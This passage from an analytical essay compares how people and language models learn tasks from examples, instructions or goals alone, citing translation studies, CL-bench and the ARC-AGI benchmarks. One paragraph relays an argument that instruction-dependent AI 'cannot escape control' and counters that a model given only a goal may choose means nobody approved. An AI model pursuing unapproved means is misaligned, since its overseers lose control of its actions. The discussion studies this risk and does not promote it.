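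The design can't completely rule out recognition. Newly generated strings and wrong labels guard against a model having memorised the cases, but counting zeros is a textbook exercise that a model could have recognised. None of the four models was a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. De Wynter expected reasoning models to score higher and still be fragile, but did not test this, so the scores are a poor guide to what the systems of 2026 can do.

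Other recent work examines which features of training lead a model to learn a task and which lead it to recognise one. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reviews evidence that a model may be limited to the tasks in its training data unless the diversity of those tasks passes a critical threshold. In the expenses example, a model trained on two limits would have to choose between them, while one trained on thousands might learn to find any limit. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that training data with many rare cases help a model select the right task when conditions change, but make it worse at generalising from few examples.

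Researchers still describe the process both ways. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes examples as activating the right part of the model's stored knowledge, whereas *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes models as learning new patterns while in use.

### Emergent abilities and a safety argument

The dispute also matters for safety, because if useful abilities can emerge unpredictably in larger models, dangerous ones might too. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

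Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) concluded that emergent abilities are largely in-context learning. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, summarises their position as that language models only follow instructions and cannot master new skills without some explicit instruction. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that gives some independent support for the link between emergent abilities and in-context learning. Researchers continued a model's training in a new language. When the switch was abrupt, in-context learning collapsed within the first 2,000 training steps. The model still learned the language, but the expected abilities never appeared.

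If Lu and colleagues are right, it seems to follow that a larger model is better at doing what people ask but won't develop dangerous skills by itself. Roitblat argues similarly from the amount of work people do for the models, saying that systems this dependent on people "cannot be autonomous, cannot escape control, and cannot be generally intelligent". His example is a medical study that compared physicians with a language model working alone. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt, and Roitblat credits the model's good diagnoses to whoever wrote it.

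But a system that needs instructions isn't necessarily safe. Somebody can instruct it to do harm, and Roitblat himself regards misuse as a real risk. Instructions can also come from a model. Reynolds and McDonell proposed "metaprompts", which get a model to write its own prompt for a task, and a harness can feed one model's output to another as an instruction. Even if we know that an ability depends on in-context learning, we can't predict from that what the next model will be able to do when prompted.

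A system can follow an instruction and still do something the instructor didn't want. If it has only a goal, it must choose the means, and it may choose means that nobody would have approved. The clerk needs Maria to tell her about the expenses desk, but Maria still can't be sure what the clerk will do there.

The experiments with labels are relevant to the claim about new skills, but they don't refute it. The models that followed reversed or abstract labels were given examples, which Lu and colleagues could count as instruction. If they do, the claim also applies to much of human learning, so it doesn't distinguish the models from people. If examples don't count, de Wynter's nonsense prompts are a problem for the claim, since the models did nearly as well without meaningful instruction.

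### What a set of examples leaves open

Suppose the old decisions in Maria's prompt include an approved claim for 45 euros and a rejected one for 60, with no claims in between. Any limit between those amounts fits the examples. A model that picks 50 is using prior knowledge that firms usually set round limits, as is a clerk who picks 50. This is a useful kind of generality, but it doesn't come from the examples.

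A tester can reduce the role of such knowledge by inventing a rule that training is unlikely to have covered, such as a limit of 47.30 euros that applies only on odd dates. If the model can then apply the rule to claims unlike those in the examples, it has learned something from the examples. Success with many such rules would be good evidence that it can learn new regularities. It would not show that the model can learn a job, because the rules are small and the tester has already decided what to include in each example.

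Failure is also hard to interpret, because the model may have missed the rule or found a different one that fits the same examples. The twenty decisions may not include a split receipt, and then even a model that is very good at finding patterns can't learn from them what the firm wants done about one. A clerk in that position would ask Maria, who could tell her in a sentence.

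## Experiments with explicit instructions, in people and in models

People can often perform a new task after one sentence of instruction. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, a psychology article, gives the example of tapping your right foot whenever you see the letter x on a page. If somebody asks you to do this, you can most likely do it without practice, although you have probably never done it before. Psychologists have studied this ability for years. More recently, researchers have also given neural networks and language models explicit instructions, from single sentences to algorithms, grammar books and manuals. Most of these experiments supply a method and test whether the learner can apply it.

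### Correct on the first trial

People can perform a new task correctly on the first trial after being told how, an ability that the neuroscientist Michael Cole and his colleagues call rapid instructed task learning. The review *Cognitive Control* describes experiments in which any stimulus, rule and response from a set of each can be combined to make a new task. Four of each would give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks. One might be to press the left button if two words both name something sweet, and another to press the right button if only one of them names something green. The instructions give people the complete method, so they don't have to devise one.

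Participants already know what sweet things are and how to press a button, and they may have practised the same rule with a different response. Brain scans suggest that they reuse these components in new tasks. In one experiment, researchers trained software to recognise the components of a task from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, and the software could also recognise them in tasks that were new to the participant. So the theory of task location, on which a prompt only points a model to something it has already learned, would partly apply to people as well, since only the combination of components is new to them.

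According to *Instructing somebody else to act*, other primates take months to learn new behaviour, if they learn it at all. An experimenter can communicate with a monkey mainly through rewards, and Turing argued in 1950 that rewards convey very little information to a pupil. *Initial learning in the brain* describes trial and error as slow and error-prone for people too, whereas those who get instructions can use a new rule at once and become fluent within a few practice trials.

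An instruction can even affect people against their intentions. *Articulatory suppression during instruction encoding impedes performance in choice reaction time tasks* describes an experiment in which people had to respond to a symbol in the middle of a display and ignore the symbols beside it. Each block of trials had new symbols and new instructions. Even on the first trial of a block, neighbouring symbols that called for a different response interfered with people's responses. They had not yet used the new rule, so reading it was apparently enough to set up the response. This looks more like loading a program than considering a lesson, and it weakens the contrast between instructing people and programming machines.

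### What schooling adds

Adults in these experiments have already had years of teaching, which affects scores even on intelligence tests, whose content few schools teach directly. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a natural experiment in Norway, where the government raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Different areas made the change at different times, essentially at random, so researchers could compare young men who had to stay at school with others who could leave. More than 100,000 men took the test at 19, when they entered military service. Each extra year of school raised IQ by an estimated 3.7 points on average, about a quarter of the 15-point standard deviation.

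Other studies give similar figures. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* summarises a meta-analysis of 142 estimates from over 600,000 people, which found gains of roughly 1 to 5 points for each additional year of education. The gain was smallest for higher education, at 1.2 points. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions whether this gain is real, because the studies behind it have a weaker design.

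Teachers supply all three grades of instruction (answers, methods and goals), along with years of practice and correction, and the estimates can't separate their effects. The estimates also leave out most of what adults learned through teaching, such as reading and arithmetic. But if a year of lessons raises scores on tests of reasoning too, then a person who follows a new rule correctly on the first trial is relying on earlier teaching for more than vocabulary.

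### Networks that work from a sentence

Nobody can list everything a person or a large language model learned before an experiment. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) avoided much of this problem by training small networks on a known set of 50 tasks, similar to those psychologists use in laboratories. In one task, two stimuli appear at different angles and the network has to respond in the direction of the fainter one. In another, it has to respond to the first stimulus if it is stronger than the second, and otherwise do nothing. A language model with fixed weights turned each written instruction into numbers, which the network received along with the stimuli. As in Cole's experiments, the instructions explained how to do each task.

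Riveland and Pouget trained each network on 45 tasks and then tested it on the other five. The best version was 83% correct on its first attempt at a new task, given only an English sentence as instruction. They also tested two networks that received codes instead of sentences. The one given an arbitrary code for each task scored 39%, because all the tasks share some requirements, such as waiting for the signal to respond. The one given a code that the researchers had built by hand to show how the tasks were related scored 88%, so an English sentence conveyed nearly as much as the hand-built code. When the researchers gave the networks the instruction for a different task, the scores of the best ones fell the most, which confirms that they had been using the meaning of the sentences.

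The choice of language model mattered a good deal. Networks that used a version of GPT-2, trained only to predict the next word, scored 57%, and those that used a version ten times larger scored 68%. Networks given only a count of how often each word appeared in the instruction scored 64%, since a word like "weaker" conveys much of what the task requires. Networks did best with a language model that had also been trained on whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another.

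In this experiment, a network performed a new task because of a one-sentence instruction, though nobody had coded the task or trained the network on it. The network could also learn an unfamiliar task from feedback on its own responses, then produce a description that a second network could follow.

But a system can be teachable without being at all general. This network could only respond to angles, and the new tasks combined parts of the tasks it had practised. When Riveland and Pouget withheld several related tasks at once, the best networks' performance fell to 71% or 72%. The networks also had more trouble with instructions that contained a condition, as 30 of the 50 did and as the expenses rule does.

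### An algorithm in the prompt

In 2022 large language models still had trouble with parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, when the string was long. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) taught the model an algorithm in the prompt, which they called algorithmic prompting. They treated each algorithm as a skill, taught several skills together, taught the model to combine them, and then had it use them as tools in larger problems. Algorithmic prompting cut errors about tenfold on long parity problems, ninefold on addition, fivefold on multiplication and twofold on subtraction, compared with the best earlier prompting method.

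Three years later, researchers at Apple reported a case in which it did not (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). They set reasoning models four kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi, and made each gradually harder. At first they gave the models only the goal and the rules. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time but almost always failed with eight, which need 255 moves. As the puzzles became harder, the models first produced more reasoning and then, close to the point where their accuracy collapsed, less, although most were well within their output limit.

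The researchers then put the standard recursive solution in the prompt as pseudocode, with a reminder to keep track of which disk was on top of each peg. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, since devising a solution should take much more computation than carrying one out.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgements credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the original results did not support claims about fundamental limits on reasoning. It said the real question was whether tests can "distinguish reasoning from typing", and that evaluators should separate reasoning ability from limits on output and check that each puzzle has a solution. It also argued that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty.

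Output limits could well matter for the largest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues allowed 64,000 tokens, and their prompt asked for the complete list of moves both in the final answer and whenever the model considered a solution in its reasoning. With twelve disks the list has 4,095 moves. If each move takes eight tokens, two copies take 65,520 tokens, which is over the limit. But two copies of the list for eight disks take only 4,080 tokens, and the collapse began at seven or eight disks. The first wrong move also came early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks and usually within the first 100 or so for ten. Shojaee and colleagues made this point in a revised version of the paper, which dropped the puzzles with more than twelve disks.

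Occasional slips don't explain the failures well either. If Claude made one mistake per 1,000 moves, at random, it would complete the 31 moves for five disks about 97% of the time, which fits its results, but it would also complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 77% of the time. Making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token did not prevent the collapse. With twelve disks, Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50, although it had got past move 100 with ten, so something about the larger puzzle evidently made the early moves less reliable.

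In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. In response to the objection about unsolvable items, Shojaee and colleagues agreed that having six or more pairs changes the puzzle, because it requires a boat that holds four people instead of three, and they removed those cases. But they replied that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. Their claim that the models collapse still stands, although the models had to find the method for this puzzle themselves.

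It is less clear whether supplying a method makes a difference. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models had probably learned its recursive solution in training, in which case stating it again would add little. To answer this criticism, the researchers ran a second test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers have to change places along a line. Again the algorithm did not help. But the algorithm they supplied was a search procedure, trying every legal move and going back when stuck, which leaves the model to find nearly every step of the solution. Neither test shows what happens when a model receives an efficient method it hasn't already learned.

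Shojaee and colleagues also did not let the models solve the puzzles by writing and running a program. They compared doing so to using software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answers and wants to know what the student understands. The restriction is fair if the aim is to test step-by-step reasoning. An employer would care more about whether the work got done, and would probably give credit to a clerk who wrote a short program to list 1,023 moves. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so the number of disks at which they failed does not show what newer systems can do.

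### One grammar book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written texts that a model could have learned from, but a linguist has described it in a 500-page grammar. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues used it in a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. They put material such as the grammar and a dictionary in a model's prompt and asked it to translate. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) reports that the models translated to some extent but did worse than a person who had the same materials and didn't speak Kalamang either.

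A grammar book contains two grades of instruction. Its explanations describe the method, while its example sentences, printed with translations, give answers to other problems of the same kind. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the two and gave them to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows some of their results on 100 test sentences. The scores are in chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale that goes up to 100.

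| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Example sentences and word pairs | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Adding the explanations to the examples did not improve translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples, but this advantage shrank to 0.7 when Aycock and colleagues arranged the examples more neatly and included word-by-word glosses. A plain word list did better than the explanations in both directions, and 800 tokens of well-chosen examples worked better than the entire book for translation into Kalamang. Most of the variation in scores depended on how many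 words in the test sentences also appeared in the prompt, so the model had apparently used the grammar book mainly for its translated words and phrases.

Gemini could still use some facts about grammar when a task required them. The researchers also had it choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a version with the words in a different order. Adding a standardised list of the language's grammatical features to the examples raised its accuracy by up to three percentage points. The list was 68,400 tokens long, not much shorter than the explanations.

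Aycock and colleagues cite research showing that people learn this kind of problem-solving best from worked examples with explanations, whereas Gemini did about as well without the explanations in its book on Kalamang. They are right to draw this contrast only tentatively, because the book was written for linguists rather than as a textbook, and nobody has tested how much a human reader would lose without the explanations. They also point out weaknesses in the original comparison with a person, who may have learned some Kalamang from the test itself.

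Petty and colleagues tested explanations in isolation by inventing languages. Software generated the vocabulary, so it could not have appeared in any model's training data. They gave the models a complete set of rules for translating sentences from one language into the other. Each rule pairs a construction in the first language with its equivalent in the second. In a small grammar for English and Japanese, for instance, one rule puts the Japanese verb after its object, and others pair "the box" with "hako wo" and "open" with "akemasu".

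OpenAI's GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, about what a human language needs, and also fell with sentences of more than 20 words. A different word order hardly affected accuracy. In most of their mistakes, the models picked the wrong word, made one up, or left the original untranslated. These results contradict the strongest reading of Aycock and colleagues, that language models can't use grammatical descriptions, and suggest that the difficulty is finding the right entry among thousands.

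Work on real languages suggests the same thing. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) reports that finding a grammar rule, when separated from applying it, was a bottleneck, and that models still had trouble applying complicated rules. The first finding resembles Bar-Hillel's 1958 objection to the advice taker, that storing facts is easy but picking out the relevant ones is hard.

Training can make a model better at using such material. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained small models on some languages and tested them on others. The prompts contained dictionary entries, translated sentences and, where available, passages of grammar, so they combined answers with methods. Rewarding the models for good translations, without prescribing how to produce them, improved their performance on the new languages,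 whereas training them to copy correct translations made them worse at most of these languages. Across five unfamiliar languages, including Kalamang, rewards raised the average score of a model with four billion parameters from 0.18 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, while copying lowered it to 0.09.

The rewarded models had learned something about using a dictionary and a grammar that carried over to new languages. Schooling may do the same for people when it teaches them how to study as well as a subject. But the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the grammar passages, and Šnajdr and colleagues review earlier work with conflicting findings on how useful such passages are.

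### Rules that exist only in the prompt

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn from a text the rules of a fictional legal system, the syntax of a new programming language or the procedures in a product manual, and then use them. Specialists wrote 500 of these texts and 1,899 tasks based on them, spending about 20 hours on each text and its tasks. The specialists invented material, altered real material, or chose obscure and recent sources to keep models from relying on their training. Without the texts, one model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

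Three of the benchmark's four categories give the model a method, as specialist knowledge, rules or procedures. The fourth mostly gives it a goal and some data, such as measurements of electrons in a magnetic field, and the model has to find the pattern itself. Dou and colleagues tested ten models, which solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average in the fourth category was 11.8%, about six points lower than in the others. Having the method seems to make the tasks somewhat easier, though the categories also differ in other ways.

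These percentages understate how much of each task the models get right, because the scoring is all or nothing. Tasks have an average of 16.6 requirements, and an answer that misses one of them fails. If a model met each requirement 92% of the time, independently, it would pass only about 25% of tasks. Real requirements aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a model can score 23.7% and still meet most of the requirements in each task. Another language model marks the answers, and people who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with over 90% of them.

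One of the tasks concerns a fictional drone company. The prompt includes the documentation for its software, and a user wants to send hazardous goods in gusting wind using a command that would override the safety checks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified the command as nonexistent and declined to use it. But its response met two of the four requirements, because the safe procedure it offered instead left out the compulsory airspace request, which the documentation described, and never filled in the drone's number or destination.

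Such omissions were common. For every model, more than half of the failed answers ignored something in the text, and at least 60% misused something. A third or more broke instructions about format. Vague instructions do not seem to be the main cause. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the specification items it checked back to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements, and only 0.4% could not be derived from the text at all.

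Models did much better with some kinds of rules than others. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved finding and applying legal provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Tasks that required legal advice, where a model has to weigh evidence and decide which principles apply, were harder. Mathematical notation invented for the test was also harder, and most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks that used it. Rules laid out as in a reference manual evidently leave the reader less to decide, and in that respect they are closer to a program.

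GPT-5.1's score rose only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, when it was allowed to reason more, and the newer GPT-5.2 scored lower, at 18.1%. In July 2026 *Agentic Context Learning* reported that twelve existing methods for improving performance on the benchmark had brought limited gains over putting the whole text in the prompt. Dou and colleagues published their scores in February 2026, and most of the models they tested have since had successors.

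### Where people and models fail

People have trouble holding a long instruction in mind. Experiments on articulatory suppression, in which people keep saying something irrelevant while they read, show that they follow new instructions less well when they can't use their inner speech. They seem to remember a rule by repeating it to themselves, which works for a sentence about buttons but would not work for a grammar book. A language model, by contrast, has the whole text in its prompt, word for word, but may fail to use the relevant line. On CL-bench, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was over 20 percentage points lower on the tasks with the longest prompts than on those with the shortest.

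People compensate by using their surroundings. A clerk with a long manual marks the important pages, goes back to them, and asks someone about anything she can't find. Somebody solving the Tower of Hanoi with real disks can see from the pegs what is left to do. The models in Apple's experiment had to keep track of the disks in text they wrote themselves. A person who had to dictate 1,023 moves from memory would probably make mistakes too, even after learning the method. So some of the difference between people and models may come from the conditions of the test.

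People and models differ more clearly in how practice affects them. People become fluent with a new rule after a few trials, and what they learn stays with them. A model can use its earlier answers while they remain in the prompt, but the next conversation begins with the same weights, which is one reason firms keep files of standing instructions for their models. Šnajdr and colleagues did improve the weights, but they used thousands of training sentences, and the models learned a general skill in using reference material.

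The scores alone don't show that people follow instructions far better than models. The people in Cole's experiments got a short rule made of familiar parts, whereas a CL-bench prompt averages 10,400 tokens and may describe an entire legal system. When models get short and complete rules, as GPT-5 did with the smallest invented grammars, they too are nearly always right. Dou and colleagues call learning from context an ability that people naturally have, but their main results include no human scores. A clerk given the drone manual on her first morning would also get no marks if her procedure was perfect except for the airspace request.

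## Tests that withhold instructions: the ARC-AGI benchmarks

In most of those experiments, somebody told the learner how to do the task. The ARC-AGI benchmarks omit such instructions, and the newest one also omits any description of the task. A laptop would do nothing on these tests, because nobody has given it a program. If a language model can solve them, its range of abilities can't come entirely from the people who write its prompts.

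François Chollet designed the benchmarks to fit his view that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the benchmarks.

### Three examples and no rule

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and then must apply that rule to a new grid. The pairs are solved cases of the same problem, like the old decisions Maria might paste into a prompt.

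Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes an ARC-AGI-2 task with three example pairs. A person might solve it like this:

1. In the first grid of each pair, she notices shapes that look like spaceships, with coloured particles inside each ship at the exhaust end.
2. In the second grid, the particles have gone from inside the ship, and a line of them extends from its nose.
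3. She concludes that the rule moves the particles out of the ship and lines them up in the direction of travel.
4. She finds the ships in the new grid, works out which way each one points, and moves the particles.

The task doesn't mention ships. The solver has to work out that inside and outside matter, and that the shapes have a front. The benchmark allows two attempts because several rules may fit the three pairs, just as any limit between 45 and 60 euros could fit Maria's old decisions. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 all failed this task.

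The tasks assume only the basic, probably innate knowledge that Chollet's plan allows. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private tasks with a program that tried combinations of operations people had written. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) therefore lists resistance to such brute-force search among the new version's aims, on the grounds that these successes provide no information about progress towards AGI.

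Training was harder to guard against. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched green to 3 and magenta to 6 in its reasoning. ARC-AGI tasks use this colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation believes that developers have trained models on many similar tasks, whether deliberately or not. Leaving the rule out of a prompt achieves less if the model has already been trained on thousands of similar rules.

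### A game with no stated goal

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with 135 small games, most of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts. At launch, the prompt included the lines "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest described how to submit a move, but not what counts as winning. The model therefore got even less help than at the lowest of the three grades of instruction, where the system is at least given the goal.

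One of the games has the code name s5i5. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation published some of the notes that OpenAI's model made while playing it. They suggest roughly the following steps:

1. The model sees coloured parts on the grid, with no labels.
2. It clicks on cells and finds that some of them are controls. Its notes record one that lengthens the part in colour 14, one that shortens the part in colour 9, and one that rotates something.
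3. It has to find out which arrangement ends the level, since nothing on the screen explains this.
4. It writes down a plan, such as extending colour 8 to length 3, retracting colour 10 to length 2, and then shortening colour 8 to length 1.
5. It carries out the plan, checks each new grid, and takes what it has learned to the next level.

The first level of each game is easy and takes the place of instructions. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far. To make sure that players can't complete these later levels by luck, the designers ran a million random moves on each game and required that the moves complete none of them.

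The designers left out instructions partly because instructions require language, which Chollet's plan excludes. The games contain no letters or numbers, and green never means "go". The foundation even keeps the games' informal names secret, because a name could give away the goal. The designers also left out instructions because they consider finding the goal part of the test. They call goal-setting a cornerstone of autonomy and argue that in real life an agent usually has to look for information. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, lists exploration, planning, memory and "goal acquisition" among the abilities that the new format requires.

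### From half a per cent to nearly everything

The score for a level compares the model's number of actions *a* with *h*, the number a fairly good human player needed on a first attempt:

level score = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that finishes only the first two levels, taking twice as many actions as the human on each, therefore scores (1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25)/15, or 5%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score.

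The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put the best launch score at 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The foundation's revised paper in April raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.50% and first place. That is roughly what a model would get for playing the opening level of four of the 55 semi-private games as well as the human, and finishing nothing else. The semi-private games are the ones the foundation uses to test commercial models. Scores then rose quickly:

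| Date in 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that Astra's successor was the first model to reach 100%, although users complained of faults. If that score came from the Provider Adapter harness, the gain over September's score was 0.1 percentage points.

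Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, though many individual players failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The comparison with *h* also leaves out everyone who didn't finish the level.

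Even so, Astra did better than the foundation's staff had expected of any model. Before the launch, they thought models would still need far more actions than people, even in games they could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The two September runs cost about $475 and $342 per game, while human testers earned about $13 per game attempted.

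### Is a harness a lesson or a memory?

Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games under two different harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, which supplies the information needed to play and lets the model select which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of the conversation when it gets too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and treats the Standard score as the "apples-to-apples" comparison between companies.

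TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised press coverage, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the plain set-up. It also noted that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness with reasoning at maximum.

Whether this counts against Astra depends on what the harness contributed. A harness can contain the entire solution. The foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. This is hard-coding, so the score doesn't measure the model's ability. A team at Duke University built another harness after seeing three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. Evidently the harness contained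 a strategy that suited only some games. The foundation therefore wanted official scores to come from models without custom harnesses. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the aim is to test the models' own intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who build systems for the benchmark.

OpenAI objected in July that the official set-up handicapped its models. The set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it with a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the set-up dropped the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this score with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the foundation describes the public games as materially easier than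 the private ones, so this comparison wasn't fair either.

In his response, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. I think that's the right rule. The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for s5i5. It keeps what the model has already worked out, and OpenAI uses the same features in its ordinary products.

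People who defend harnesses often compare them to a person's notebook. This harness is easier to defend than that comparison suggests, because it restores something the human testers had. They had no notebook, but they remembered why they had made their last move. A clerk who forgot her reasons after every claim would do badly at the expenses desk, and nobody would say that restoring her memory meant doing her job for her. The 96.7% that TNW noticed fits this reading. With reasoning effort set to none, the model presumably had few private thoughts to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping and condensing the rest of the record.

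The plain score still matters because the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. People also need to be able to choose what to write down. Astra's 62.7% suggests that it was much worse at choosing what to write down than at playing the games.

Gary Marcus makes a different objection in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*. He argues that most recent progress has come from harnesses rather than larger models, and that a harness "is really symbolic AI" because it consists of loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. Symbolic AI is the older tradition of programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, as McCarthy's advice taker would have done. If Marcus is right, systems with harnesses rely on hand-written programs, so the sceptic's reason for crediting programmers applies again.

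Marcus is right about what harnesses are made of, but a model can write the rules instead of a person. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program for finding its way, then one for combat and one for predicting the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. No engineer had written a patrol solver, though one had decided to give Astra a place to run code. Marcus could fairly say that the model needed symbolic tools. ARC Prize treats results from PRO-LONG as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them directly with those of its human testers.

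Extra machinery doesn't always help. In an open competition on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that the best run of one winning entry used a profile that switched off all its extra machinery. By contrast, Strands Agents reports that Opus 5, using its open-source harness, completed every level and scored 99.95% by its own measurement. Outside teams can practise only on the public games, and a high score on those may partly reflect what the builders had already seen.

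### Twenty-nine candidates and three judges

Johan Land's system for ARC-AGI-2 is harder to judge. Land, an independent researcher, built a search around existing models, chiefly GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, instead of training his own. In February 2026 he reported a score of 72.9% on the semi-private tasks, at $38.99 per task. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, his system scored 94.5%.

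For each task it does the following:

1. It generates up to 29 candidate solutions independently. Some come from models that reason about the grids as text, some from models that look at them as images, and some from models that write code.
2. If the early candidates agree strongly, it stops there, which saves money on easy tasks.
3. Otherwise it puts all the candidates and their reasoning into one long prompt, and three judges, which are also language models, each choose the best two answers.
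4. A judge's first choice gets two points and the second gets one. The two answers with the most points become the system's two attempts.

Land designed it this way because the right answer to a hard task is often one that few of the candidates give. The judges solved seven more of the public tasks than a majority vote would have, and they accounted for only 13% of the cost.

Land's contribution was substantial, since the same models did far worse without his search. He gave the models a way to organise their work, as a manager might ask several clerks to look at a claim separately and then compare notes, but he supplied no rule for any task. When he used prescriptive prompt templates to tell the models how to think, their answers became more alike and the results got worse. AI also helped him with the design, which makes the credit even harder to divide.

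Under Chollet's rule for ARC-AGI-3, Land's system can't be used to measure the model, because Land built it for the benchmark. It is still good evidence of what the models could already do. The judges mostly choose from answers the models have produced, so for most of the extra tasks some model must have found the right rule at least once in up to 29 tries. The models lacked a reliable way to recognise it. On the spaceship task, all 29 candidates were wrong, so the search made no difference.

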